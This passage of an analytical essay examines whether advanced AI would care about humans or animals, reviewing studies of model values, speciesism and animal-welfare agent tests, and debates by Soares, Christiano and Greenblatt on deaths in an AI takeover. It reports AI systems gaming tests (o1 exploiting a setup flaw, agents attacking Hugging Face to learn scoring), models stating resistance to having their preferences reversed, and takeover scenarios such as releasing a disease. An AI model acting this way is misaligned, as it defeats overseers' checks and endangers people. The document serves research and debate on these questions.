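Skilled predators are another hard case. A cat can probably catch a mouse by learning how mice move, without imagining what it is like to be one. But Louis Liebenberg, who has studied tracking in the Kalahari, describes human trackers who put themselves in an antelope's place to work out where it will go. They use their own minds to model the animal, much as Sutskever describes. Some may also feel for the antelope, but they still kill it because they want the meat.

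Some of Sutskever's other remarks to Patel also count against his suggestion. He recalled a patient who had lost his emotions through brain damage. The man remained articulate and could solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever thinks evolution may have hard-coded emotions as a guide to what is worth doing. He also thinks it built in people's strong social desires, such as wanting others to think well of them, but he finds it mysterious how it did so. Genes could easily connect pleasure to a good smell, but there is no sensor for social standing. He considered whether genes might mark a fixed place in the brain for such desires, but rejected the idea because in children who have lost half of their brain, the regions can all move to the other half.

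Wanting approval is different from caring about others, but if evolution had to build in the first, it may have had to build in the second too. In that case, concern for others would not be just a by-product of efficient modelling, and developers would have to find a way to build it into an AI. Sutskever says he knows of no good hypothesis for how evolution built in desires of this kind.

### Whether an AI would use the same circuits

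Using yourself as a model for others is efficient only if they are like you. Railton notes that an infant may start this way, but she then needs more reliable expectations, so she comes to represent other people's minds in their own right. She learns that others can want different things, then that they can believe different things, and later that they can hide what they feel. A superintelligence would have even more reason to model others separately. If it didn't mind being switched off and assumed that people felt the same about dying, it would predict their behaviour very badly. It would also have plenty of capacity for a separate model of human beings, so it might gain little from using one model for both itself and them.

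Current language models provide more support for Sutskever's idea. The Assistant character seems to be built from the same representations as the human characters in the training text, so the model probably already uses some of the same representations for itself and for others. But the Assistant can take on those characters' malice as well as their sympathy, and nobody knows whether an AGI would have the same design.

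Railton thinks an artificial system could simulate other people's states without reliving their experiences, provided it modelled them skilfully and gave "intrinsic weight" to their goals. This seems right, but modelling people skilfully would not by itself lead a system to give their goals that weight.

### Whether it would be sentient

Whether the AI would be sentient is an open question, though Sutskever told Patel that it would be. Some theories tie consciousness to the way a system processes information, which a computer might be able to copy, while others tie it to having a living body. An AI's testimony is weak evidence, because it learned to talk about feelings from people who have them. If the AI had no feelings, it would have none to extend to others, and half of Sutskever's case would fail.

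An insentient AI might still be able to care in some sense. Nicolas Danziger and his colleagues have studied people born unable to feel pain, who recognised pain in other people's faces about as well as anyone else. They tended to underestimate how much an injury hurt when they couldn't see or hear the victim's reaction, but the more empathic among them did better. So people can respond to a kind of suffering they have never felt. However, they had all presumably known fear, grief or disappointment, and an insentient AI would have nothing similar to draw on.

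A sentient AI might not care about us either. Its feelings could be quite unlike ours; for example, it might be distressed by a failed prediction but not by the loss of one of its copies. Or it might sympathise mainly with other AIs. Humans keep a great many pigs in factory farms even though pigs, like humans, are sentient and feel pain. Sutskever himself conceded that people's empathy for animals might not be "big enough".

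Patel objected that people could lose out even if the AI cared about every sentient being, because most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, possibly quadrillions of them. With ten billion people and one quadrillion AIs, humans would be about one sentient being in 100,000, so human interests would seldom decide the choices of an AI that weighed everyone's interests equally. Sutskever agreed that care for sentient life might not be the best criterion, though he wanted it on a short list of ideas for companies to consider. He added that people might not like the results if an extremely powerful system pursued even such a sensible aim single-mindedly. He thought it would help to cap the power of the strongest superintelligence, but was not sure how to do it.

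## Which human commitments would be learned, and what current models show

An AGI that learned its ethics from people would learn from people who disagree about which beings matter. Some Jain monks sweep their path to avoid crushing insects. Elizabeth I enjoyed watching dogs attack a chained bear, and the British Parliament did not ban the sport until 1835. Roman parents could abandon an unwanted baby to die, and slave owners in many societies treated people as property. Today, some people who would be horrified to eat a dog eat pigs.

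Moral circles also differ within a country. *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) describes research in which most adults said they would save a human stranger before a chimpanzee, even if the human was no more intelligent. American children aged five to nine put humans ahead of animals much less strongly than American adults did, so people probably learn part of this ranking as they grow up. Two AIs could therefore copy human commitments faithfully and still treat a pig very differently, depending on which humans they copied.

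### Whose answers a model gives

*Which Humans?* (Atari et al., 2023) reports the results of giving one of OpenAI's GPT models questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about subjects such as religion, family and trust. The model answered most like people in the United States and culturally similar countries. The further a country's culture was from America's, the less the model's answers resembled those of people there, with a correlation of about −0.7. A model that learns mostly from English text would probably show this pattern even if nobody intended it.

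Asking a model moral questions in another language changes its judgments, but doesn't reliably make them match those of the people who speak that language. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) compares models' judgments of moral dilemmas with those of native speakers of each language. The values that predicted the models' judgments varied by language and matched the speakers' own values only in some cases.

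Models may also exaggerate a human trait. Most people think it is worse to cause a harm than to let the same harm happen, a tendency called omission bias. In a 2025 PNAS article, Cheung, Maier and Lieder reported that language models favoured inaction in moral dilemmas more strongly than people did. An AI nurse with this bias might leave a patient's ventilator alarm unanswered, even though it would never switch the ventilator off. Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. The researchers suspected that post-training was the cause.

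A model risks nothing by answering a survey or giving advice, so these results show which norms the models know and repeat, but not whether a model would follow them when it had something to lose.

### If lesser ability means lesser standing

Many people justify eating animals by saying that animals understand less than people do. A pig can't make plans for next year or read a novel. But a machine could use the same justification against humans:

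1. Humans may give animals' interests less weight because animals have lesser mental abilities.
2. If lesser ability justifies lesser weight, it does so whichever being is the abler one.
3. A superintelligence would surpass humans in these abilities, perhaps by more than humans surpass pigs.
4. So a superintelligence may give humans' interests less weight than its own.

In this argument, the AI needs no alien motives because it would be applying a human principle consistently. It could claim to be behaving ethically, and people who accept the first premise would find it hard to object.

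Most people, however, have never said exactly what principle they follow. Several principles would explain why someone eats pork but protects other people, and they would have very different consequences for humans living under a superintelligence that adopted them.

| Principle | What it implies about pigs | What it implies about humans under a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Abler minds count for more | They count for less than people | They count for less than the AI |
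| Every mind above a threshold counts equally | They fall below the threshold | They count fully, if the AI puts the threshold below them |
| Favour your own kind | People may put people first | The AI may put AIs first |
| Favour humans | People come first | Humans come first |
| Equal suffering counts equally | People should mostly stop eating them | They count as much as any being that can suffer as much |

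The first four principles fit the behaviour of someone who eats pork and protects people, so an AI could not tell from that behaviour which of them to learn. They conflict only when something more capable than people exists, and no society has faced that situation. Philosophers and novelists have written about it, but they disagree.

#### A threshold of personhood

People most often resist the argument by adopting the second principle, which holds that a being that can reflect on its life, make plans and respond to reasons is a person, and that all persons count equally. The philosopher John Rawls compared this equality to being inside a circle, where a point near the middle is no more inside than a point near the edge. Hospitals already work this way when they don't give a chess champion a kidney sooner than a bus driver.

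Newborn babies and some people with severe cognitive disabilities would not meet a threshold high enough to exclude pigs, yet nearly everyone thinks they deserve full protection. Defenders of the threshold can include them because they are human, but then the principle is partly about species, and an AI might use the same reasoning to justify favouring AIs.

A superintelligence might also put the threshold somewhere else, at some ability that it has and no human does. It might suspect that humans chose self-awareness because that threshold included humans and excluded pigs. Defenders can reply that the choice isn't arbitrary, because someone who can ask "Why are you doing this to me?" is owed an answer, however clever the other party is. I find this persuasive, but it doesn't guarantee that an AI would learn the threshold principle instead of the first one, since both appear in what people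 write.

#### A wider circle

Other people expect an AI that understood human ethics to care about more beings than humans do now. Campaigners against slavery and cruelty to animals often won by appealing to principles their opponents already held. An AI could continue this process by learning what people would think after more reflection. In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed building an AI that would do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be.

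Moral circles have also shrunk in some respects. Many societies once gave great weight to the wishes of dead ancestors, but few Europeans now do. Factory farming spread in the same century as laws against cruelty to animals. From this history, someone could predict either that reflection would lead people to protect pigs or that it would lead them to find better rationalizations for eating them.

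Animals would also have no say in Yudkowsky's proposal, because the AI would consult only humans. If it consulted only the chief executive of the company that built it, he might come to care about everybody after enough reflection, but few people would want to depend on that. Animals would have to depend on humans in the same way, and humans have treated animals much worse than most chief executives have treated people. But if people who knew all the facts and had thought carefully still didn't care about pigs, it isn't obvious that an AI company would be entitled to overrule them.

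### What models say about animals

Jotautaitė and colleagues tested whether models recognise speciesism and object to it. They used a language model to write 1,003 statements, such as a remark that new buffalo-hide boots are very durable, and checked them by hand. Seventeen models then judged whether each statement was speciesist and whether it was morally wrong. On average, the models called 86% of the statements speciesist but only 34% morally wrong.

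The models' disapproval largely followed Western custom. They condemned 49% of the statements about fur but 28% of those about meat, and 69% of those about rabbits but 27% of those about sheep. Newer models weren't reliably more critical. Claude 3.5 Sonnet condemned 30% of the statements, and the next two versions condemned about 20%.

These models can clearly identify speciesism. Their failure to condemn most of it doesn't show a misunderstanding, since a person who sees nothing wrong with leather boots would answer the same way. The benchmark also covers only practices common in Western countries, and the models' judgments might differ on whale meat or bullfighting.

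Models also wrote about animals differently depending on how Westerners use them. Given the start of a sentence about killing, processing or eating a pig, cow or chicken, four models continued it in an approving or neutral way 59% of the time. They refused 95% of the time when the animal was a cat, dog or dolphin. A pig is no less able to suffer than a cat, so the models seem to have learned a cultural commitment.

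#### The chimpanzee and the human

Another of the team's experiments is directly relevant to the capacity argument. In it, a human and a chimpanzee are dying of the same disease, and there is only enough medicine for one. The researchers varied each one's mental ability and said that both could suffer equally. In an earlier study, 296 Americans favoured the human in every such case, even when the chimpanzee was more mentally able.

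The seven models answered differently from the Americans. When the human and the chimpanzee were equally able, all seven rated saving either one as equally right. When the chimpanzee was abler, five favoured the chimpanzee and two had no preference. When the human was abler, six favoured the human, and more decisively than the Americans had. People usually answer that the human should be saved, and often give the human's greater ability as a reason. The models had picked up that reason rather than the usual answer, and applied it even when it favoured the chimpanzee.

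This pattern would worry someone who expects an AI to use the capacity argument against humans, but it is weak evidence of what an AI would do. The scenarios described the patients' mental abilities prominently, so the models may have relied on those abilities mainly because they had little other information. Jotautaitė and colleagues suggest repeating the test with a clearly irrelevant difference to see whether the models would use that too. The scenarios also didn't include a choice between a human and a more able AI.

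The same models were much more partial to humans when asked whom to save from sinking boats. They nearly always chose one human over 100 dogs or pigs, a stronger preference than American adults had shown. Yet the models gave less speciesist answers than Americans on a questionnaire about attitudes to animals. On its scale from 1 to 7, where higher scores are more speciesist, the models scored between 1.8 and 3.3, while Americans averaged about 3.6. The researchers thought the models had probably seen these tests in their training data, so the models may have learned which answers people consider enlightened.

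A model can also easily use the vocabulary of animal welfare without taking the animals' side. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) uses questions from the ANIMA test, formerly the Animal Harm Benchmark, that are designed to account for this. Each question has two answers that share most of their vocabulary and both mention the animals' welfare. One concludes in the animals' favour, while the other accepts the harm as a fair trade-off or defers to custom. A model that prefers the first answer shows more than familiarity with the words, but it gives up nothing by choosing it.

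### What agents do to animals

Researchers have recently begun to test what models do when their task conflicts with an animal's welfare. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026), ten models acted as travel agents. A customer might ask for an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, and the model would search a list of six to eight activities and book one. Some activities exploited animals, and the researchers wrote one of these to match the request better than anything else on the list.

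A model choosing at random would have picked a harmless activity 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 did so 64.7% of the time, and the other nine models did worse, with GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 both at 19%. When the researchers told the models that their employer valued "the people, animals, and places" a trip touches, every model improved, by 17 to 77 percentage points. Most of the models therefore knew which activities harmed animals, or could work it out, but usually didn't act on this unless told their employer cared.

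The models may be less callous than the 65% figure suggests. An agent that considered only what the customer wanted would nearly always have booked the harmful activity, so most of the models were either partly avoiding it or choosing on some other basis. A human travel agent might also book the bullfight, believing the decision was the customer's.

The models' choices also varied widely between activities. They avoided a swim with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time but a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time. They tended to avoid activities more often when the effects on animals had received more publicity, with a correlation of 0.58 across the 13 scenarios. One would expect this if they had learned which practices people complain about. A model that had learned to care about animals would have had less reason to treat the dolphins in Hawaii differently from the animals in Orlando.

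#### The tractor game

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh et al., 2026) tests whether a model will use extra fuel to spare an animal. The model directs two tractors harvesting corn. When an animal blocks the way, the model can drive over it without penalty or go around it, which usually takes 2 units of fuel. Hitting a rock uses up 10 units and dents the tractor. Each of the nine models played 30 games and avoided nearly all the rocks, so poor driving didn't cause the animals' deaths.

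The researchers first told the models they would be scored on the corn they delivered, their teamwork and their morality, without saying what morality required. GPT-5.6 Terra drove over 0.4% of the animals it met, and GPT-4o mini drove over 98.8%. The researchers then removed the references to morality from the instructions.

| Model | Animals driven over when the instructions mentioned morality | When they did not |
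|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

Claude Haiku 4.5's written reasoning shows the change. With morality in the instructions, it noted that a pig was a living creature and that a moral agent would spend the fuel. Without morality in the instructions, it reasoned in the same situation that a pig "is not a rock" and drove on. The first six models in the table wrote out their reasoning before choosing, which also mattered. When the researchers switched off Haiku's reasoning but kept morality in the instructions, it drove over 94.3% of the animals.

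A small change in the instructions could have a large effect. Adding four lines about operating the tractor, with no mention of animals, raised Claude Sonnet 5's rate from about 3% to 18% and Gemini's from about 4% to 39%. Adding the same amount of irrelevant text had no such effect. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that the lines led the models to reason like machine operators instead of moral agents, though they could not identify the exact cause.

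All nine models killed wild animals more often than farm animals. If the type of animal made no difference, the probability that all nine would lean the same way is

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^9 = \tfrac{1}{256} \approx 0.4\%$$

This calculation treats the models as independent, although they learned from much of the same text. The models also killed more boars than pigs, even though the two animals are very similar, so they may have been protecting the farmer's property or treating some of the wild animals as pests.

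The models were supposed to harvest their own corn, but all of them also took corn from the neighbour's field, whether or not the instructions mentioned morality. The game paused to prompt them about each animal but never about stealing. They may have detected a moral question mainly when the game presented it as a choice.

#### How much the game shows

When the instructions mentioned morality, several models followed a norm against killing animals, even though this used extra fuel. The sacrifice was small, since no tractor ever ran out of fuel, and Terra harvested the most corn while sparing nearly every animal. Sonnet's restraint was real but weakened when sparing animals took more fuel. Its rate of killing them rose from 17% to 38.7% when the fuel needed to go around an animal increased from 1 unit to 8.

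The version whose instructions left out morality is closer to a test of caring, because no rule protected the animals. All eight models in the table failed it, but some had remarked that they were playing a game. People run over animals in video games without being cruel, and the models may have reasoned the same way, although the instructions told them to act as if the farm were real. Likewise, a model that spares an animal in a game has not shown that it would care about a real one.

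The results also count against the hope that more capable models will automatically be kinder. Kill rates did not track the models' general capability, and reasoning greatly reduced those rates only when the instructions already mentioned morality.

### How models trade human lives

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of how models value different people. The researchers showed 23 models pairs of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which state of the world each model preferred. They repeated the questions with the order reversed, because models often favour whichever option comes first. They then gave each outcome an average value $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, which allows for inconsistent answers. In this model, the probability of choosing outcome $x$ over $y$ is

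$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $x$ has an average value of 1, $y$ has 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model will choose $x$ about 84% of the time. The formula predicted the choices of larger models better. The largest models also contradicted themselves less than 1% of the time by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

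Mazeika and colleagues then compared numbers of lives in different countries. They estimated that GPT-4o would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life, and that it valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and both above lives in the United States. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They say the model may deny such preferences when asked about them directly.

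These exchange rates need careful interpretation. Mazeika and colleagues assume that the value of saving $N$ people from a country rises with the logarithm of $N$:

$$U(N) = a\ln N + b$$

To simplify, suppose $a$ is the same for both countries. The number of American lives worth one Japanese life is then

$$\frac{N_{\text{US}}}{N_{\text{Japan}}} = e^{(b_{\text{Japan}} - b_{\text{US}})/a}$$

If the two values of $b$ differ by 2.3 and $a$ is 1, the ratio is about 10. If $a$ is 0.5, the ratio is about 100. A small $a$ means that the number of people saved has little effect on the model's choices. A large ratio could therefore reflect either a strong preference for saving Japanese people or a mild preference combined with a small $a$.

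#### Are these preferences stable?

Someone who prefers a modest improvement in a city's hospitals to a new stadium should also prefer a larger improvement in the hospitals to the stadium. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models' preferences are consistent in this way. They took 100 of the outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' study and wrote six variations on each, three better and three worse. They compared all seven versions with 30 other outcomes. A model passed a comparison if improving the outcome never made the model less likely to choose it.

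| Model | Comparisons passed without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The full-sized model was less consistent than the mini version, so size didn't reliably make preferences more coherent, contrary to what Mazeika and colleagues had suggested. The test is strict, since one small dip among seven results counts as a failure. Even so, a model that often switches to the stadium when the hospital plan improves doesn't seem to have settled values about hospitals. Answers to the questions about lives could have the same problem. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) also describes earlier studies in which models' apparent values changed with the language, the order of the questions or the format of the answers.

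#### Do the preferences motivate anything?

A model's preferences might be consistent without affecting what it does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, confirmed that seven models ranked lives by nationality, religion and species, and that these rankings predicted about 94% of new choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. They told the models that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving the lives of people from a certain country. Other models judged the work without knowing which outcome was at stake.

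If the models had wanted their preferred outcomes, they should have worked harder for them. But judges preferred the work written for the more valued outcome only 51.2% of the time, about what chance would produce. The models could write better, since urging them to try harder produced the better piece 76.8% of the time. They also wrote worse when winning would fund something generally harmful, and judges chose that work only 40.5% of the time. Avoiding obvious harm thus affected the models' work, but their rankings of nationalities apparently did not.

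This makes it unlikely that these models were secretly acting to benefit Japanese people. The rankings could still do harm, because a model could act on them when its job was to choose between people. Zhou and Ackerman mention an earlier study in which models' preferences matched the advice they gave about charitable donations. A government that used such a model to distribute emergency aid would have reason to worry about the model's ranking of nationalities, even if the model had no goals of its own.

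In terms of the four degrees of sharing a norm, the forced choices show a model's stated preferences. Most of the models surely know the norm that human lives count equally, but some don't apply it consistently when choosing between groups. The writing experiment comes closer to testing whether the models care, and it found no sign that they cared about the outcomes they ranked highest.

### Whether AIs favour AIs

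Mazeika and colleagues also found that GPT-4o valued the wellbeing of some other AIs above that of some humans. If AIs generally had this preference, it would support the idea that they would stick together as people usually imagine a species would. But this result comes from the same kind of forced choice, and nobody has shown that GPT-4o would give anything up for another AI.

In their 2025 PNAS article on AI–AI bias, Laurito and colleagues looked for favouritism in a more practical setting. Models chose between products, research papers and films from short descriptions, some written by people and some by language models. The models chose items with AI-written descriptions more often than human judges did. This could harm a shopkeeper who writes her own advertisements if her customers let AIs do their shopping. But the models may simply have favoured a style of writing that resembled their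 own, so the result isn't evidence of loyalty.

AI agents have cooperated on a large scale without permission. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had worked together in a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how a test they were taking was scored. They may have cooperated because they had the same task, so the attack doesn't show that they cared about one another.

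### Why none of this shows keeping

None of these experiments gave a model power that people couldn't take back, so they can't show whether a model would keep a norm if it had such power. The tractor drivers could not stop the researchers from ending the game, and the travel agents could not take over the travel company. A longer or more realistic game wouldn't solve this, since a capable model might still recognise it as a test.

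Current experiments can test the easier question of whether a commitment survives further training. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained the small model Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents that linked being a helpful AI with compassion for animals. It scored 77% on ANIMA, whereas a model trained on compassionate answers to questions scored 40%. The documents contained about 27 times as much relevant text as the answers, so the comparison doesn't show that documents teach compassion better. The document training also raised the model's score for compassion towards humans, whom the documents hadn't covered.

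The researchers then gave the model ordinary training that had nothing to do with animals. After 5,000 examples, its advantage had disappeared. The examples contained no arguments against compassion, and the model had gained no power that could have corrupted it. A larger model, or one that learned compassion throughout pretraining, might retain it better. But if a commitment can fade this easily by accident, developers have to recheck it after every stage of training, and can't assume that an AGI will have the values they gave an earlier version.

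By contrast, Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models disliked outcomes in which their preferences would later be reversed, especially their strongest ones. This was only a stated preference, and the researchers saw no sign that the models were resisting retraining. But if more powerful AIs acted on it, a ranking of human lives by nationality could be as hard to remove as a concern for pigs.

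## Whether slight concern, law or trade could protect humans

An AGI might have no concern for people, or its concern might be as weak and unreliable as most models' concern for animals in the tractor game. People could still survive if slight concern were enough to protect them, or if AIs with no concern for them had reasons to respect their property and trade with them.

### The price of Earth's sunlight

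In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) expects that a superintelligence completely indifferent to people would burn the world's plants and animals for energy, since it could have that energy as well as the Sun's. If it surrounded the Sun with collectors, Earth would freeze. The AI would also have a reason to get rid of people who had just built one superintelligence and might build a rival. Soares accepts that an AI that cared about people would spare them, much as people still keep horses they no longer need for transport. But he thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as making it want everything its developers intend.

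Sparing Earth would cost such an AI very little sunlight. The Sun's light spreads over a sphere whose radius $d$ is the distance to Earth, about 150 million kilometres, and Earth blocks a disc whose radius $R$ is about 6,400 kilometres. Earth's share of the light is therefore

$$\frac{\pi R^2}{4\pi d^2} = \frac{R^2}{4d^2} \approx 4.5 \times 10^{-10}$$

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. Some people who want faster AI development argue that the solar system is so large that superintelligences would leave Earth alone. Yudkowsky (2024) answers them in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* with a comparison to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire. The same share of Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and he won't send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it.

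The comparison assumes that at least one AI would want all the light. Yudkowsky's evidence for this includes a 2024 security test of OpenAI's model o1. The program that o1 had to break into failed to start, so o1 searched the network, found a flaw in the test set-up, and used it to start a new copy of the program, which printed the answer. Yudkowsky argues that training an AI to solve hard problems makes it persistent in this way, and that a company with an easygoing AI would go on to build a more profitable one. This is good evidence that AIs will be persistent, but an AI can be persistent without wanting more energy, as a chess program is when it defends every pawn. An AI would want the Sun's whole output only if it had a goal that more energy always helped it achieve.

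The Arnault comparison shows that wealth doesn't imply generosity. Yudkowsky claims no more than this, and he grants that Arnault could easily spend $77 on something he wanted. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, had already argued that humans are more likely to survive because sparing them would take so little of an AI's resources. In his reply to Soares, he guessed that killing everyone would increase those resources by only a billionth to a trillionth, so even a tiny preference for or against human survival would outweigh that gain. A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100, and people spend far more than that on preserving the environment or honouring gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%.

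### How much concern would be enough

Suppose an AI gives a weight $w$ to human survival and $1-w$ to its resources, measured as a fraction of the most it could get. If sparing people costs it a fraction $c$ of those resources, it will value the result at $(1-w)(1-c)+w$ if it spares them and at $1-w$ if it kills them. It will therefore spare them if

$$w > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

When $c$ is tiny, this is almost the same as requiring $w$ to be larger than $c$. If sparing Earth meant losing only sunlight, an AI would spare it as long as it gave human survival a weight of more than about 4.5 parts in ten billion.

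An AI could keep people alive on even less energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, as Yudkowsky notes, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts. That is roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth, although the real need would be higher because growing food wastes a lot of energy. An AI with extremely slight concern for humans might therefore take nearly all the light and keep people in a shelter with lamps.

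Delay may matter more to the AI than lost sunlight, however. An AI that wanted to keep Earth habitable would have to build its factories more slowly, and Christiano guessed that this would delay it by about a month. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt also expects delay to be the AI's largest loss. The following examples use invented numbers to show how the importance of a month's delay depends on the AI's circumstances.

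| What sparing people costs the AI | Fraction of its resources lost | Weight on human survival needed |
|---|---|---|
| Earth's share of the sunlight | 4.5 in ten billion | 4.5 in ten billion |
| A month's delay, if it will use its resources for ten billion years | 8 in a trillion | 8 in a trillion |
| A month's delay, if it values each year 5% less than the one before | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| An extra 1-in-1,000 chance of losing everything | 0.1% | 0.1% |
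| A month's delay in a race with an equal rival, if industry doubles every month | 33% | 25% |

A patient AI with no rivals would need hardly any concern for people to spare them, but one as impatient as a human investor would need nearly ten million times as much concern as giving up the sunlight alone would require. Greenblatt points out that impatient AIs would also gain less from taking over, because that takes time, and would be more willing to make deals with people.

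In the last example, an AI that pauses for a month ends up with a third of the two AIs' combined industry instead of half. Speed barely increases the total the AIs will eventually have, but it could decide which of them gets it. Christiano therefore thought that war between AIs was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares doubted there would be such long struggles, because he expected a single AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly.

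Human concern for animals also tends to give way in wartime. When the Prussian army besieged Paris in 1870 and caused a famine, Parisians ate dogs, cats and the two elephants from the zoo, even though many of them had presumably liked the elephants.

Soares's worry that people would build a rival superintelligence applies less once an AI is secure. A commenter on his post suggested that the AI could assign several AI police officers to each person, and that running them would take little energy compared with keeping the person alive. An AI still fighting for control might not be able to spare the officers.

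### Concern for humans as they are

Soares's main objection is that an AI's slight concern might not be for people as they are now. He compares this to humans preserving nature but also redesigning it, perhaps to end the suffering of wild animals or to suit human taste. An AI that cared slightly about something like humans might replace them with a facsimile it liked better. Similarly, Arnault gives large sums to causes he chooses, including the rebuilding of Notre-Dame, but this doesn't help a stranger who wants $77.

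Soares and Christiano continued the argument in a second exchange in 2023. Soares said there were many ways to care about what weaker beings want, and most would turn out badly for them. An AI might grant people's wishes so literally that only the most careful people would survive. It might also have to decide whether to give a baby what it wants now or let the baby grow up. He doubted that even humans have the kind of concern people hope an AI will have. He thought that if we met a young alien civilisation, we would be tempted to teach it the meaning of friendship instead of helping it get what it wanted.

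Christiano replied that most people would try another way of helping if they found that the aliens hated their help. An AI could avoid killing people without a perfect theory of what is good for them. He also argued from the example of humans, the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed. He estimated that they would spend more than a millionth of their resources on protecting weaker beings, although evolution had no goal of making them kind. The more separate preferences a mind has, the more likely it is that at least one of them is slightly kind.

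Yudkowsky had attributed human kindness to various accidents, such as the need to trade favours and the use of empathy to predict other people, and he thought AI training was very unlikely to repeat them. Christiano answered that if so many different things can contribute to kindness, it is probably easier to produce than Yudkowsky thinks.

Christiano's argument is stronger here. One example of a species that shows kindness is weak evidence, but it makes it hard to defend near-certainty that AIs will have none, especially when developers train them on human writing and reward them for being helpful. However, slight concern protects the weak only from harm that gains the strong almost nothing. People would probably not kill every hen on Earth for a trillionth of their income, yet they keep hens in cages to save a few pence on a box of eggs. An AI with the same concern for people might refuse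 to exterminate them for a little sunlight, but treat them badly whenever it had more to gain.

By the end of the exchange, Soares thought it somewhat more likely that an AI would keep existing people alive but change them in some direction it preferred. Humanity would have survived if survival were measured only by the number of people alive. Greenblatt, however, counts such a change as death if it gives people wildly different preferences without their informed consent.

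Another reader of Soares's post suggested that an AI trained on human culture might learn to respect other beings' boundaries. Such an AI would leave people alone because they were already there, without caring much about them, and might do the same for intelligent octopuses. This idea would avoid Soares's objection, because an AI can leave people alone without knowing what is good for them. It resembles Carlsmith's proposal for an AI whose motives make it reject certain actions. But the norm would have to be strong enough to hold when people were in the way, as they would be in a race between AIs.

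### Deaths in a takeover

Greenblatt combined several of these considerations into a rough estimate. He assumed that AIs with goals their developers never intended had already seized nearly all power by means other than honest trade. He estimated that about half of the people alive would die, with about a 25% chance that everyone would. He describes his notes as very speculative.

He first considers industrial growth, which might boil the oceans even if the AIs had nothing against people. He thinks there is an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and an 80% chance that a slight motive would be enough. Multiplying these gives a 68% chance that people would survive for this reason. He then allows for stronger motives and for AIs that don't want rapid growth, and puts the chance that industrial growth would wipe out humanity at about 15%.

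The takeover itself could also kill many people. An AI might release a disease to make resistance impossible, for example, and slight concern would be unlikely to stop it if this greatly improved its chances. Weaker AIs might kill more people than stronger ones would, because they would find it harder to win without doing so. If industrial growth does not wipe everyone out, Greenblatt expects the takeover to kill about a quarter of humanity on average. He thinks an AI that actively wanted to kill people, or to change them beyond recognition, is less likely. His overall estimate is that 35% of people would die on average if humanity avoided extinction, so the expected share of deaths is

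$$0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.35 \approx 0.51$$

The 85% figure partly depends on the unusual idea that someone else might offer the AI something in exchange for sparing people. For instance, an AI that expected to meet powerful aliens might keep humans alive in case the aliens cared about them and would trade for their safety. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would save records of human brains to sell to aliens, but he doesn't think this is what people have in mind when they hope to survive.

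A reader of Greenblatt's notes accepted the general structure of the argument but gave only a 10–15% chance that the AIs would care even slightly. He gave a 1% chance that they would get this preference from training, and attributed most of the rest to future trade with aliens. Replacing Greenblatt's 85% with the midpoint of the reader's range, 12.5%, reduces the chance that slight concern is both present and sufficient from 68% to 10%. The two broadly agree that sparing people would take few resources, but neither estimate deserves much confidence because there is no direct evidence about the motives of AIs that have seized power.

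### Law instead of shared values

Hanson, who regards AIs as our descendants, thinks people worry too much about whether AIs will care about them. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he compares a future with very capable robots to retiring abroad. A pensioner choosing a country would care mostly about low prices and the risk of being robbed, and little about how its people answered a survey on values. Hanson argues that if robots kept the peace with people under the same law they used among themselves, people could live comfortably on their savings, even without skills that robots wanted to buy.

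He adds in *Seek Peace, Not Values* that people already use trade, contracts and treaties to live peacefully with strangers who look and behave differently. AIs would only need to be similar enough to people to use these methods. This requires much less of them than concern does, since two companies can keep a contract even if each would be glad to see the other go bankrupt.

The AIs would have their own reasons to keep such a law. AIs with different goals would need a way to settle disputes and protect their property, and if they seized one group's property, other owners might fear that theirs would be next. This would fit Barnett's prediction that AIs will seek legal rights and jobs.

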